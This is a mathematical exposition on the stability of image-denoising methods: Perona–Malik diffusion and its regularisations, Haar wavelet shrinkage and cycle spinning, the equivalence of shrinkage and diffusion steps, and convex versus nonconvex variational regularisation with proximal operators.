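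The remedy works because blurring limits how steep a signal can be. If the values of $u$ lie between $a$ and $b$, the slope of $u_\sigma$ is at most about $0.4\,(b - a)/\sigma$. For grey values from 0 to 255, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, this bound is about 102, so the diffusivity never falls below $\nu \approx 0.01$. At each moment the equation therefore diffuses forwards everywhere with at least this strength, and fine ripples in $u$ can no longer amplify themselves.

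Pre-smoothing also helps in practice. The original filter treats strong noise as edges and may even enhance it, while the modified one disregards fluctuations narrower than $\sigma$ when detecting edges. A disadvantage, Alt-Veit notes, is that the new equation no longer performs gradient descent on an energy. In *Time-Delayed Perona-Malik Type Problems*, Amann regularises in time instead of space, proves well-posedness and reports numerical evidence that this works better than spatial smoothing.

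Weickert's 1998 framework extends the result of Catté and colleagues to a large class of pre-smoothed filters, including filters that smooth more strongly along an edge than across it. He proves that each filter in this class has a unique solution that stays within the starting image's range of values, depends continuously on that image, and converges to a constant image with the same mean brightness. The framework doesn't require a monotone flux, so it includes filters that enhance contrast.

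He draws the practical conclusion that similar images remain similar after filtering, which matters for stereo pairs and for neighbouring slices of a medical scan. How similar is another matter. For starting signals $f$ and $\tilde f$ with solutions $u$ and $\tilde u$, his proof gives

$$\|u(t) - \tilde u(t)\|^2 \le \|f - \tilde f\|^2 \exp\!\Big(c\int_0^t \|\partial_x u(s)\|^2\,ds\Big)$$

with some constant $c > 0$, where the norm is the continuous counterpart of the Euclidean one. The integral is at most $\|f\|^2/(2\nu)$, because $\|u\|^2$ falls at a rate of at least $2\nu\|\partial_x u\|^2$ and cannot fall below zero. With $\nu = 0.01$, the exponent can thus be as large as $50\,c\,\|f\|^2$. This is an upper bound and the true growth may be much smaller, but the theorem itself promises continuity and no useful factor.

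### Well-posedness on a grid, and the size of its constant

Practitioners had used the original Perona–Malik filter for years without pre-smoothing and without the severe problems the theory would suggest. Weickert and Benhamouda (1997), in *A semidiscrete nonlinear scale-space theory and its relation to the Perona-Malik paradox*, explained why by proving that sampling the signal on a finite grid is enough to make the filter well-posed, even though time remains continuous and $\Phi$ still decreases beyond $\lambda$. They also proved that the solution stays within the range of the original signal, preserves its mean and converges to a constant.

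On a grid, the equation becomes a system of ordinary differential equations, one for each sample:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = A(u)\,u.$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $A(u)$ contains the diffusivities between sample $i$ and its neighbours, divided by $h^2$, with minus their sum on the diagonal. Weickert lists five conditions on $A$ that together guarantee all of these properties:

- $A$ depends on $u$ in a Lipschitz-continuous way.
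- $A$ is symmetric.
- The columns of $A$ sum to zero.
- The off-diagonal entries of $A$ are nonnegative.
- $A$ connects every sample to every other, at least through intermediate ones.

For the Perona–Malik diffusivity one can check all five in a few lines. None of them mentions the monotonicity of $\Phi$.

The theorem would be of limited use if continuous dependence allowed the same explosive growth as before, so the size of the constant matters. The calculation for two continuous solutions also works on the grid. Let $w = u - v$ be the difference between two solutions and let $Dw$ be the list of its slopes, $(w_{i+1} - w_i)/h$. Then

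$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\|w\|_2^2 = -\sum_i \big(\Phi((Du)_i) - \Phi((Dv)_i)\big)\,(Dw)_i \;\le\; \frac18\,\|Dw\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{2h^2}\,\|w\|_2^2.$$

The first inequality holds because $\Phi$ never falls more steeply than $-\tfrac18$. The second holds because taking differences between neighbours at most doubles the norm, so that $\|Dw\|_2 \le 2\|w\|_2/h$. It follows that

$$\|u(t) - v(t)\|_2 \le e^{t/(2h^2)}\,\|u(0) - v(0)\|_2.$$

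With $h = 1$ and $t = 10$, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$. Linear diffusion up to that time would blur with a standard deviation of about 4.5 samples. At $t = 40$ the factor is about 490 million, and halving the grid size gives the same factor at $t = 10$. Perona and Malik also proposed the exponential diffusivity $g(r) = e^{-r^2/(2\lambda^2)}$, whose flux falls more steeply, with a minimum slope of about $-0.45$. The factor is then about $e^{1.8\,t/h^2}$, or about 57 million for $h = 1$ and $t = 10$.

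The growth rate in the exponent of these upper bounds can occur, at least initially. On a long ramp with slope $\sqrt3\,\lambda$, a tiny zigzag perturbation that alternates in sign from sample to sample initially grows at exactly the rate $1/(2h^2)$. It slows down once the zigzag is no longer tiny or the flattening at the ends of the ramp reaches it. Range stability also limits the total growth. Two signals of 256 samples with values between 0 and 1 can never be more than 16 apart, so a perturbation of size 0.001 can grow by a factor of at most 16,000. This does not bound the Lipschitz constant, because the limit on the growth factor rises as the perturbation gets smaller.

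The constant drops to 1 if all values of both signals lie in a common interval of length at most $\lambda h$. Then no slope initially exceeds $\lambda$, and range stability ensures that this remains true. Both solutions therefore stay in the region where $\Phi$ increases, so the distance between them cannot grow.

The visible effect of the instability is *staircasing*, in which a smooth edge breaks up into flat pieces separated by jumps. Posmentier observed it in 1977, when he simulated ocean salinity with an equation of the same type and a smooth profile turned into steps. Staircasing occurs because backward diffusion amplifies small differences in slope. For example, if neighbouring samples on a ramp differ by 3, except for one gap of 3.1, then one step with $\lambda = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\tau = \tfrac12$ widens the larger gap by about 0.008 and narrows the gaps on either side by about 0.004.

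Weickert and Benhamouda proved that the explicit scheme preserves monotonicity, so staircasing is essentially the only instability that appears in practice. The differences $d_i = u_{i+1}^k - u_i^k$ show why. After one step, the new difference is

$$a_{i-1}\,d_{i-1} + (1 - 2a_i)\,d_i + a_{i+1}\,d_{i+1},$$

and for $\tau \le h^2/(2g_{\max})$ none of these coefficients is negative. If no difference was negative before the step, none is afterwards. A rising edge may turn into a staircase, but every stair leads up.

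In the numerical studies that Weickert cites, finer grids produced more stairs, as expected, since the constant $e^{t/(2h^2)}$ grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The explicit scheme behaves the same way because a single step can move two signals further apart where their slopes exceed $\lambda$, even when every value stays in range.

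## Wavelet shrinkage and its stability proofs

Wavelet shrinkage removes noise in a single pass instead of many small steps. The first stage, analysis, converts the signal into numbers called coefficients, in which noise and signal are easier to tell apart. The second, shrinkage, reduces the coefficients that look like noise, and the third, synthesis, converts the result back into a signal. Analysis and synthesis preserve distances, so whether the filter is nonexpansive depends on the slope of the one-variable function that shrinks each coefficient.

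### The Haar wavelet on two samples

The Haar wavelet compares neighbouring samples in pairs. For a pair $(f_0, f_1)$, analysis computes

$$c = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d = \frac{f_0 - f_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The scaling coefficient $c$ holds the mean of the pair and the wavelet coefficient $d$ holds the difference. Shrinkage leaves $c$ alone and replaces $d$ with $S(d)$, where $S$ is the *shrinkage function*. Synthesis then gives

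$$u_0 = \frac{c + S(d)}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_1 = \frac{c - S(d)}{\sqrt2}.$$

The best-known choice is *soft shrinkage*. It has a threshold $\theta$, sets every coefficient of size up to $\theta$ to zero, and moves all others towards zero by $\theta$:

$$S(r) = \operatorname{sgn}(r)\,\max(|r| - \theta,\, 0).$$

With $\theta = \sqrt2$, the pair $(10, 6)$ becomes $(9, 7)$. The mean stays at 8, and each sample moves towards it by $\theta/\sqrt2 = 1$.

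A longer signal is a row of such pairs. One can repeat the analysis on the scaling coefficients, halving their number each time, until only one is left. Each repetition is called a level and captures differences on a coarser scale. A signal of 1,024 samples that is constant except for one jump has at most 10 nonzero wavelet coefficients out of 1,023, because only one coefficient per level compares samples from both sides of the jump. Independent Gaussian noise, however, has the same strength in every coefficient. A threshold slightly above the noise therefore removes most of the noise and keeps most of the jump.

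### Why soft shrinkage is nonexpansive

The Haar transform is orthonormal, which means that it preserves Euclidean length. For a pair, one can check directly that $c^2 + d^2 = f_0^2 + f_1^2$. Let $W$ be the matrix of the whole transform, over any number of levels, and let $F$ be the complete filter. For two signals $x$ and $y$:

1. The coefficients are exactly as far apart as the signals, $\|Wx - Wy\|_2 = \|x - y\|_2$.
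2. The graph of the soft function is continuous and consists of straight pieces with slope 0 or 1. So $|S(a) - S(b)| \le |a - b|$ for any two coefficients, and shrinkage cannot increase the distance. The scaling coefficient does not change.
3. Synthesis preserves distances too, so $\|F(x) - F(y)\|_2 \le \|x - y\|_2$.

The same proof works for any orthonormal wavelet and for thresholds that vary from level to level, but it requires the same thresholds for both signals. Software often sets $\theta$ using a noise level estimated from the data, so two inputs may get different thresholds $\theta$ and $\theta'$. This can add up to $|\theta - \theta'|$ to the difference between each pair of output coefficients.

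For other shrinkage functions, the argument gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the filter, which is the larger of 1 and the Lipschitz constant of $S$. The constant cannot be smaller because a perturbation can change a single coefficient and leave the rest unchanged. Multiplying the constants of successive stages rarely gives the exact constant of the whole, as it does here.

### Averaging over shifts

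A drawback of fixed pairs is that the result depends on where the recording starts. In the signal $(0, 0, 10, 10)$, the jump falls between two pairs, so one level of shrinkage leaves it unchanged. If the recording had started one sample later, the jump would fall inside a pair and shrinkage would reduce it.

Coifman and Donoho's remedy is *cycle spinning*, which shifts the signal, applies the filter, shifts the result back, and averages over all shifts. A single Haar level needs only two versions, one for each way of pairing neighbours. In the second pairing, the first and last samples have no partner and stay unchanged. Steidl, Weickert and colleagues (2004), in *On the Equivalence of Soft Wavelet Shrinkage, Total Variation Diffusion*, report that cycle spinning over all levels of a signal with $N$ samples requires computation proportional to $N \log N$, compared with $N$ without shifts.

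Cycle spinning preserves nonexpansiveness. Shifting both signals doesn't change the distance between them, so each shifted filter $F_1, \dots, F_m$ is nonexpansive. By the triangle inequality, their mean is too:

$$\Big\|\frac1m\sum_j F_j(x) - \frac1m\sum_j F_j(y)\Big\|_2 \le \frac1m\sum_j \|F_j(x) - F_j(y)\|_2 \le \|x - y\|_2.$$

### Hard and garrote shrinkage

Soft shrinkage reduces every large coefficient by $\theta$, including those from real edges, so it lowers contrast. Two popular alternatives, *hard shrinkage* and *garrote shrinkage*, avoid most of this loss. Both set coefficients up to $\theta$ to zero. Hard shrinkage leaves larger coefficients unchanged, while garrote shrinkage replaces each larger coefficient $r$ with $r - \theta^2/r$, so the reduction fades as $r$ grows.

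Take a threshold of 10 and two nearly equal coefficients, 10 and 10.1.

| Function | $S(10)$ | $S(10.1)$ | Output distance ÷ input distance | Same ratio for 10 and 10.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Garrote | 0 | 0.199 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Hard | 0 | 10.1 | 101 | 10,001 |

Hard shrinkage jumps at the threshold, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The garrote function is continuous, and its slope above the threshold is $1 + \theta^2/r^2$, which falls from 2 at $r = \theta$ to 1.25 at $r = 2\theta$, so the filter's Lipschitz constant is 2. Cycle spinning doesn't necessarily lower this constant. On a long ramp where the differences between neighbouring samples put every wavelet coefficient slightly above the threshold, a tiny zigzag perturbation roughly doubles in both pairings, and therefore in their mean.

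Every nonexpansive shrinkage function with a threshold loses contrast. If $S$ is nonexpansive and $S(\theta) = 0$, then $S(r) \le r - \theta$ for every $r > \theta$, and soft shrinkage attains this bound. A function that removes coefficients up to $\theta$ but reduces some larger one by less than $\theta$ must therefore have a slope above 1 somewhere in between. The loss of contrast can make denoising worse. On Mrázek and colleagues' piecewise constant test signal, hard and garrote shrinkage both removed noise better than soft shrinkage at every noise level.

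### Statistical guarantees are a different matter

Wavelet shrinkage is famous for its optimality theorems, which one could easily mistake for stability results. Donoho and Johnstone proposed soft shrinkage with the threshold $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ for $n$ coefficients with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For $n = 1024$ this is about $3.7\,\sigma$. With a probability that tends to 1 as $n$ grows, no noise value exceeds this threshold. (The convergence is slow. The probability is about 82% for a thousand coefficients and 86% for a million.)

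Donoho (1995), in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, proves two properties of this method. The first is that if the noise in every coefficient is at most $\theta$, the output is at least as smooth as the true signal, up to a constant factor, in a wide range of smoothness measures. To see why, let $\mu$ be a true coefficient and $y$ its noisy version. Soft shrinkage returns either zero or a value of size $|y| - \theta \le |\mu|$, so no output coefficient is larger in magnitude than the true one. If the true signal is zero, the output is therefore exactly zero.

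The second property concerns accuracy. It rests on an *oracle inequality*, which Johnstone describes as a bound on an estimator's mean squared error in terms of the best possible, but unknowable, choice of model. With $\mu_i$ for the true coefficients and $\hat\mu_i$ for the shrunken ones, the inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i (\hat\mu_i - \mu_i)^2 \le (2\log n + 1)\Big(\sigma^2 + \sum_i \min(\mu_i^2, \sigma^2)\Big).$$

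The sum on the right is the error of an oracle that keeps or drops each coefficient, whichever adds less error. Keeping a coefficient adds $\sigma^2$, and dropping it adds $\mu_i^2$. For $n = 1024$ the factor in front is about 15. Donoho concludes that, for many classes of smooth signals at once, the worst-case error of soft shrinkage is within a logarithmic factor of the *minimax risk*, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

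Both theorems compare the output with the true signal under random noise, whereas stability compares the outputs for two inputs. Donoho also considers an adversary who may change each true coefficient $\mu$ by up to $\delta$. Soft shrinkage with threshold $\delta$ then returns each coefficient with an error of at most $\min(|\mu|, 2\delta)$. This bound still concerns the distance from the true signal and does not shrink as two inputs get closer together, so it gives no Lipschitz constant.

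Hard shrinkage shows that a bound on the error does not guarantee stability. With threshold $2\delta$, it satisfies a similar bound. If it drops a coefficient, then $|\mu| \le 3\delta$ and the error is $|\mu|$. If it keeps one, then $|\mu| > \delta$ and the error is at most $\delta$. So the error never exceeds $\min(|\mu|, 3\delta)$, even though the function jumps by $2\delta$ at its threshold. Conversely, a filter that returns zero for every input is perfectly stable but useless as an estimator.

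### One shrinkage step is one diffusion step

Mrázek and colleagues proved that, on a single level, shift-invariant Haar shrinkage is the same operation as one explicit step of nonlinear diffusion. Take a grid size of 1 and an odd shrinkage function, meaning $S(-r) = -S(r)$, and let $\delta_i = f_{i+1} - f_i$ be the difference between neighbours. In the pairing that joins samples $i$ and $i+1$, shrinkage changes $f_i$ into

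$$f_i + \frac{\delta_i}{2} - \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,S\!\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

The other pairing joins samples $i-1$ and $i$, and gives the same expression with $-\delta_{i-1}$ in place of $\delta_i$. The mean of the two results is

$$u_i = f_i + \Big[\frac{\delta_i}{4} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,S\!\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt2}\Big)\Big] - \Big[\frac{\delta_{i-1}}{4} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,S\!\Big(\frac{\delta_{i-1}}{\sqrt2}\Big)\Big].$$

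An explicit diffusion step has the form $u_i = f_i + \tau\,\Phi(\delta_i) - \tau\,\Phi(\delta_{i-1})$, with the flux function $\Phi(\delta) = g(\delta)\,\delta$. The two coincide if each bracket equals $\tau\Phi$. Setting $r = \delta/\sqrt2$ and solving for $S$ gives

$$S(r) = r\,\big(1 - 4\tau\, g(\sqrt2\, r)\big).$$

Every diffusivity therefore has a matching shrinkage function, and vice versa. Shrinkage removes most of the coefficient where the diffusivity is high and leaves $S(r)$ close to $r$ where it is near zero, as at a steep edge. For example, hard shrinkage corresponds to a diffusivity of $1/(4\tau)$ for small differences and zero for large ones.

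Differentiating the formula gives $S'(r) = 1 - 4\tau\,\Phi'(\sqrt2\,r)$. The slope of $S$ therefore exceeds 1 exactly where the flux decreases, so the backward diffusion that sharpens edges is the same phenomenon as the steep part of the garrote function. For Perona–Malik diffusion with $\tau = \tfrac14$, the steepest slope of $S$ is $1 + \tfrac18 = 1.125$, because $\Phi'$ never falls below $-\tfrac18$. One step can stretch the distance between two signals by a factor of at most 1.125. For 40 steps, which smooth up to time 10, the bound is $1.125^{40}$, or about 111, compared with the earlier bound of 148 for continuous time.

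### The step limits as conditions on the shrinkage function

The two step limits for diffusion become simple conditions on $S$, for all $r \ge 0$:

| Condition on $S$ | Condition on diffusion | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| $-r \le S(r) \le r$ | $0 \le \tau g \le \tfrac12$ | range stability; monotone signals stay monotone |
| $0 \le S(r) \le r$ | $0 \le \tau g \le \tfrac14$ | sign stability as well |

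The two conditions also describe what happens to a pair of samples. If $S(r) = r$, the pair is unchanged; if $S(r) = 0$, both samples move to their mean; and if $S(r) = -r$, they swap places. Under the first condition, both samples stay between their two old values, and so does the mean over the two pairings. Under the second, the samples can move closer together but cannot pass each other.

The first condition is necessary for range stability because if $S(r) > r$ for some $r$, a spike of height $\sqrt2\,r$ on a zero background grows. Some good denoisers are designed to violate this condition. In *Learning a Generic Adaptive Wavelet Shrinkage Function for Denoising*, Alt and Weickert (2019) trained a function for images that reduces small coefficients and amplifies larger ones. In one of their comparisons, allowing amplification lowered the mean squared error from 156.3 to 148.7.

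Each pairing is sign stable under the second condition, but this does not prove that their average is, because the mean of two signals can have more sign changes than either signal. For example, $(3, -1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1, 3)$ have one sign change each, while their mean $(1, -1, 1)$ has two. Mrázek and colleagues therefore applied the total positivity argument to the matrix of the averaged filter. They could rely on the existing proof for diffusion to show that the filter preserves monotonicity.

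Soft, garrote and hard shrinkage all satisfy $0 \le S(r) \le r$, so on a single level all three are range stable, norm stable and sign stable. Hard shrinkage is still discontinuous, even after averaging over shifts. With $\theta = 10/\sqrt2$, the shift-averaged version turns $(0, 0, 10, 10)$ into $(0, 2.5, 7.5, 10)$ but leaves $(0, 0, 10.01, 10.01)$ unchanged. These inputs are 0.014 apart, but their outputs are 3.5 apart, about 250 times as far.

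These range and sign results hold for one level only, whereas most applications use several. Consider hard shrinkage on two levels with $\theta = 6$, averaged over all four shifts, and a single spike of height 10 in a long row of zeros. The fine coefficient of the spike has size 7.1 and survives, but the coarse one has size 5 and disappears. The output around the spike is

$$(0.625,\ 1.25,\ -0.625,\ 7.5,\ -0.625,\ 1.25,\ 0.625),$$

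which leaves the range of the input and has four sign changes where the input had none. Steidl and colleagues discuss such artefacts as a frequent problem of multi-level shrinkage and study thresholds that vary with the level as a way to avoid them. The proof that soft shrinkage is nonexpansive has no such restriction and covers any number of levels.

### Where shrinkage meets total variation

The total variation of a signal is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring samples. Total variation (TV) diffusion uses the diffusivity $g(r) = 1/|r|$, so the flux is 1 or $-1$ whatever the size of the slope. Two samples on their own approach each other at constant speed, meet after a time $t = |f_1 - f_0|/2$, and then stay together. Soft shrinkage has the same effect as its threshold grows, and so does TV regularisation, which selects the pair $(u_0, u_1)$ that minimises

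$$(f_0 - u_0)^2 + (f_1 - u_1)^2 + 2\alpha\,|u_1 - u_0|.$$

Steidl and colleagues proved that all three methods give the same result on a two-sample signal if $\theta = \sqrt2\,t = \sqrt2\,\alpha$. For example, the pair $(10, 6)$ becomes $(9, 7)$ at $t = 1$ and $(8, 8)$ for all $t \ge 2$.

For longer signals, TV diffusion and TV regularisation still agree exactly in one dimension, but shift-invariant soft shrinkage only approximates them. The shrinkage threshold corresponding to a diffusion time $\tau$ is $\theta = 2\sqrt2\,\tau$, because each of the two pairings contributes half of the result. Starting from $(0, 0, 10, 0, 0)$ with $\tau = 1$, TV diffusion gives $(0.5, 0.5, 8, 0.5, 0.5)$ and shrinkage gives $(0, 1, 8, 1, 0)$. The results differ because TV diffusion moves equal neighbours as one block, while a single shrinkage step can change only the spike and its immediate neighbours.

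The TV diffusivity is unbounded near slope zero, so the ordinary explicit scheme has no safe step size, because however small $\tau$ is, some neighbouring samples may be close enough to overshoot. Soft shrinkage approximates TV diffusion by capping the diffusivity at $1/(4\tau)$, and Steidl and colleagues show that the resulting scheme is range stable for every $\tau$. The scheme is also nonexpansive for every $\tau$ because it averages soft shrinkage filters. Large steps reduce accuracy, however, since the scheme matches the ordinary one only where neighbouring samples differ by at least $4\tau$.

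For images, *Diffusion Filters and Wavelets* (Weickert, Steidl and colleagues, 2005) reports that soft Haar shrinkage and TV diffusion also agree on a block of two by two pixels. For general diffusivities, however, *From Two-Dimensional Nonlinear Diffusion to Coupled Haar Wavelet Shrinkage* (Mrázek and Weickert, 2005) found that the usual practice of shrinking horizontal, vertical and diagonal coefficients separately does not correspond to a diffusion step. The diffusivity depends on the size of the whole gradient, so the amount of shrinkage in one direction has to depend on the coefficients in the others. The slope of a function of one variable is then no longer enough to determine whether the filter is nonexpansive.

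## Variational regularisation and its stability proofs

Diffusion and wavelet shrinkage are procedures for computing a cleaner signal. Variational regularisation instead defines the cleaner signal as the one that minimises an energy, and leaves open how to compute it. For a signal $f$ sampled at grid size 1, the energy is

$$E(u) = \sum_i (u_i - f_i)^2 + \alpha\,R(u), \qquad R(u) = \sum_i \Psi(u_{i+1} - u_i).$$

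The first sum is the data term, which keeps $u$ close to $f$. The *regulariser* $\Psi$ penalises differences between neighbouring samples, and the parameter $\alpha > 0$ sets the weight of this penalty. Stability depends mainly on whether $\Psi$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. If $\Psi$ is convex, the minimiser is a nonexpansive function of the data; otherwise it can change discontinuously as the data vary.

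Combettes and Pesquet (2009) also interpret the energy statistically in *Proximal Splitting Methods in Signal Processing*. If the noise is Gaussian and signals with a higher penalty are less probable before the data are observed, the minimiser is the most probable signal given the data.

### Four penalties

The constant $\kappa > 0$ separates small differences from large ones.

| Penalty | $\Psi(r)$ for $\lvert r\rvert \le \kappa$ | $\Psi(r)$ for $\lvert r\rvert > \kappa$ | Convex? |
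|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | $r^2$ | $r^2$ | yes |
| Total variation (TV) | $2\lvert r\rvert$ | $2\lvert r\rvert$ | yes |
| Huber | $r^2$ | $2\kappa\lvert r\rvert - \kappa^2$ | yes |
| Truncated quadratic | $r^2$ | $\kappa^2$ | no |

The Tikhonov penalty blurs edges. It is 100 for a rise of 10 between two neighbours, but only 10 if the same rise is spread evenly over ten differences. The TV penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favour gradual edges. Huber's penalty behaves like Tikhonov's for small differences and much like TV for large ones. The truncated quadratic penalty is the same for all differences above a threshold, so reducing such a difference doesn't lower the penalty unless it falls below the threshold.

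### Why a convex regulariser gives a nonexpansive filter

A minimiser exists because $E$ is continuous and grows without bound as $u$ moves away from $f$. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ both minimise $E$. At their midpoint, the data term is $\tfrac14\|u - v\|_2^2$ below the average of its values at $u$ and $v$, and a convex $R$ is at most the average of its values at the same two points. If $u$ and $v$ differed, the midpoint would therefore have less energy than the minimum, which is impossible, so the minimiser is unique.

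The proof of nonexpansiveness needs a substitute for the gradient, because the TV penalty has a kink at zero. A *subgradient* of $R$ at $u$ is any vector $p$ with

$$R(w) \ge R(u) + \langle p,\, w - u\rangle \quad \text{for all } w,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If $R$ is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient. Now take two inputs $f$ and $\tilde f$ with minimisers $u$ and $v$.

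1. The optimality condition for $u$ is that $p = 2(f - u)/\alpha$ is a subgradient of $R$ at $u$. For smooth $R$, this just sets the gradient of $E$ to zero. Likewise, $q = 2(\tilde f - v)/\alpha$ is a subgradient at $v$.
2. Subgradients are monotone. Setting $w = v$ in the inequality for $p$ and $w = u$ in the one for $q$, and adding the two, gives $\langle p - q,\, u - v\rangle \ge 0$.
3. Let $n = f - u$ and $\tilde n = \tilde f - v$ be the parts that the filter removes. By step 2, $\langle n - \tilde n,\, u - v\rangle \ge 0$.
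4. Since $f - \tilde f = (u - v) + (n - \tilde n)$, expanding the square gives

$$\|u - v\|_2^2 + \|n - \tilde n\|_2^2 \le \|f - \tilde f\|_2^2.$$

This property, called *firm nonexpansiveness*, is slightly stronger than nonexpansiveness. If an input perturbation of size 1 changes the output by 0.8, it can change the removed part by at most 0.6. The Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, because adding a constant to the input adds the same constant to the output.

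The proof uses only the convexity of $R$, so it also covers images and penalties on the size of the whole gradient, where the slope of a one-variable shrinkage function is no longer enough to establish stability. $R$ and $\alpha$ must be the same for both inputs, as with the thresholds in soft shrinkage.

The proof also assumes exact minimisation, but the error from stopping early is easy to bound. A signal whose energy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum lies within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the minimiser. Stopping early therefore adds at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the distance between two outputs, or 0.002 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

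### The proximal operator

The map from data to minimiser is an example of a *proximal operator*. For a convex function $F$ (with mild technical conditions), it is

$$\operatorname{prox}_F(f) = \arg\min_u \Big(F(u) + \tfrac12\|u - f\|_2^2\Big).$$

Halving $E$ doesn't change its minimiser, so variational denoising computes $\operatorname{prox}_F$ with $F = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}R$. Moreau introduced the proximal operator in 1962 to generalise projection. If $F$ is zero on a convex set and infinite outside it, $\operatorname{prox}_F(f)$ is the point of the set nearest to $f$. Clipping grey values to the interval $[0, 255]$ is one such projection.

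Soft wavelet shrinkage is a proximal operator too, with $F$ equal to $\theta$ times the sum of the absolute wavelet coefficients. According to *Proximal Algorithms* (Parikh and Boyd, 2013), the mean of several proximal operators is also a proximal operator. Soft shrinkage averaged over shifts therefore also minimises an energy with a convex penalty, although the penalty is generally not total variation.

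Firm nonexpansiveness matters when one applies a filter repeatedly, because iterating a merely nonexpansive map may not converge. For example, $x \mapsto -x$ preserves all distances, but its iterates alternate between $x$ and $-x$ forever. A firmly nonexpansive map is the mean of the identity and some nonexpansive map, which makes it an *averaged operator*. Parikh and Boyd explain that repeated application of an averaged operator converges to a fixed point if one exists, and that a composition of averaged operators is again averaged. The fixed points of $\operatorname{prox}_F$ are the minimisers of $F$. For the penalties above these are the constant signals, so repeated denoising with a convex $\Psi$ eventually flattens any signal to its mean.

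### A jump on two samples

Two samples are enough to show what can happen without convexity. Let $D = f_1 - f_0 \ge 0$ be the difference in the data and $d = u_1 - u_0$ the difference in the output. The minimiser keeps the mean, since $\Psi$ depends only on $d$, so each sample moves by $(D - d)/2$ and the data term equals $(d - D)^2/2$. With the truncated quadratic penalty, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, we have to minimise

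$$\frac{(d - D)^2}{2} + 0.5\,\min(d^2, 1).$$

The best $d$ is one of two candidates. Treating the difference as noise gives $d = D/2$, with energy $D^2/4$. Treating it as an edge gives $d = D$, with energy 0.5. The two energies are equal at $D = \sqrt2 \approx 1.414$. As $D$ increases past this value, the best $d$ jumps from about 0.71 to about 1.41.

| Penalty | $d$ for $D = 1.41$ | $d$ for $D = 1.42$ | $d$ for $D = 3$ |
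|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | 0.705 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| TV | 0.41 | 0.42 | 2 |
| Huber | 0.705 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.705 | 1.42 | 3 |

With the truncated quadratic penalty, the outputs in the first two columns are about 71 times as far apart as the inputs. This factor grows without limit as the inputs approach the threshold from opposite sides, so the filter has no finite Lipschitz constant. However, it is the only one of the four that leaves the clear edge of height 3 intact, and Alt and colleagues remark that nonconvex variational methods can outperform convex ones.

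For general $\alpha$ and $\kappa$, the output difference jumps by a factor of $1 + 2\alpha$ when $D$ reaches $\kappa\sqrt{1 + 2\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the jump worse.

Gradient descent also produces a jump, but at a different value of $D$ from the exact minimiser. For $D$ between 1 and 2, both candidates are local minima of the energy, and gradient descent can stop at either, depending on where it starts. If it starts at the data, it ends at $d = D/2$ for $D < 1$ and stays at $d = D$ for $D > 1$, so the output difference jumps from 0.5 to 1 at $D = 1$.

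### One minimisation is one implicit diffusion step

At a minimum, the derivative of $E$ with respect to each $u_i$ is zero. For a differentiable $\Psi$ this gives

$$\frac{u_i - f_i}{\alpha} = \Phi(u_{i+1} - u_i) - \Phi(u_i - u_{i-1}), \qquad \Phi(r) = \tfrac12\Psi'(r).$$

The counterpart for continuous signals is the Euler–Lagrange equation,

$$\frac{u - f}{\alpha} = \partial_x\Big(\tfrac12\Psi'(\partial_x u)\Big).$$

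This is the diffusion equation with its time derivative replaced by the change from $f$ to $u$, divided by $\alpha$. The right-hand side contains the new signal $u$, not the old signal $f$, which makes the step *implicit*. As Scherzer and Weickert (1998), in *Relations between regularization and diffusion filtering*, put it in general terms, regularisation is diffusion filtering with a single implicit time step. The stopping time is $\alpha$ and the diffusivity is

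$$g(r) = \frac{\Psi'(r)}{2r}.$$

The Tikhonov penalty corresponds to linear diffusion and the TV penalty to TV diffusion. For the Huber and truncated quadratic penalties, $g$ is 1 when $|r| \le \kappa$. When $|r| > \kappa$, $g$ is $\kappa/|r|$ for the Huber penalty and 0 for the truncated quadratic. The regulariser is convex exactly when the flux function $\Phi$ never decreases, the same condition that made continuous diffusion nonexpansive.

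A single large step only approximates diffusion. For a signal of two samples with the Tikhonov penalty and $\alpha = 0.5$, diffusion up to time 0.5 multiplies the difference between the samples by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, while one minimisation multiplies it by 0.5. Ten minimisations with $\alpha = 0.05$ give 0.39, and ten explicit steps with $\tau = 0.05$ give 0.35. Alt and colleagues use the explicit version to build variational methods into networks, with enough steps $m$ that $\tau = \alpha/m$ satisfies the step limit. Such a network does not compute the minimiser exactly, so the minimiser's stability proof does not automatically apply to it.

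On real images, the difference between one regularisation step and many can be small. *Scale-Space Properties of Nonstationary Iterative Regularization Methods* (Radmoser, Scherzer and Weickert, 1999) applies a slightly modified TV penalty to a noisy magnetic resonance image. It compares one minimisation at $\alpha = 10$, 30 and 100 with 10, 30 and 100 minimisations at $\alpha = 1$, respectively. The differences were visible only after subtracting one result from the other. Scherzer and Weickert also found no significant difference for TV, but found that iteration handled noise better with the Tikhonov penalty.

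### Why the implicit step has no step limit

A long explicit step can overshoot because it computes the flow from the slopes before the step. An implicit step uses the slopes after the step, so the flow between neighbouring samples shrinks as their values approach each other and cannot push them past each other.

In linear diffusion of a long zigzag signal, an explicit step of length $\alpha$ multiplies the zigzag by $1 - 4\alpha$, and an implicit step multiplies it by $1/(1 + 4\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 10$ these factors are $-39$ and $1/41$, so only the explicit step amplifies the zigzag.

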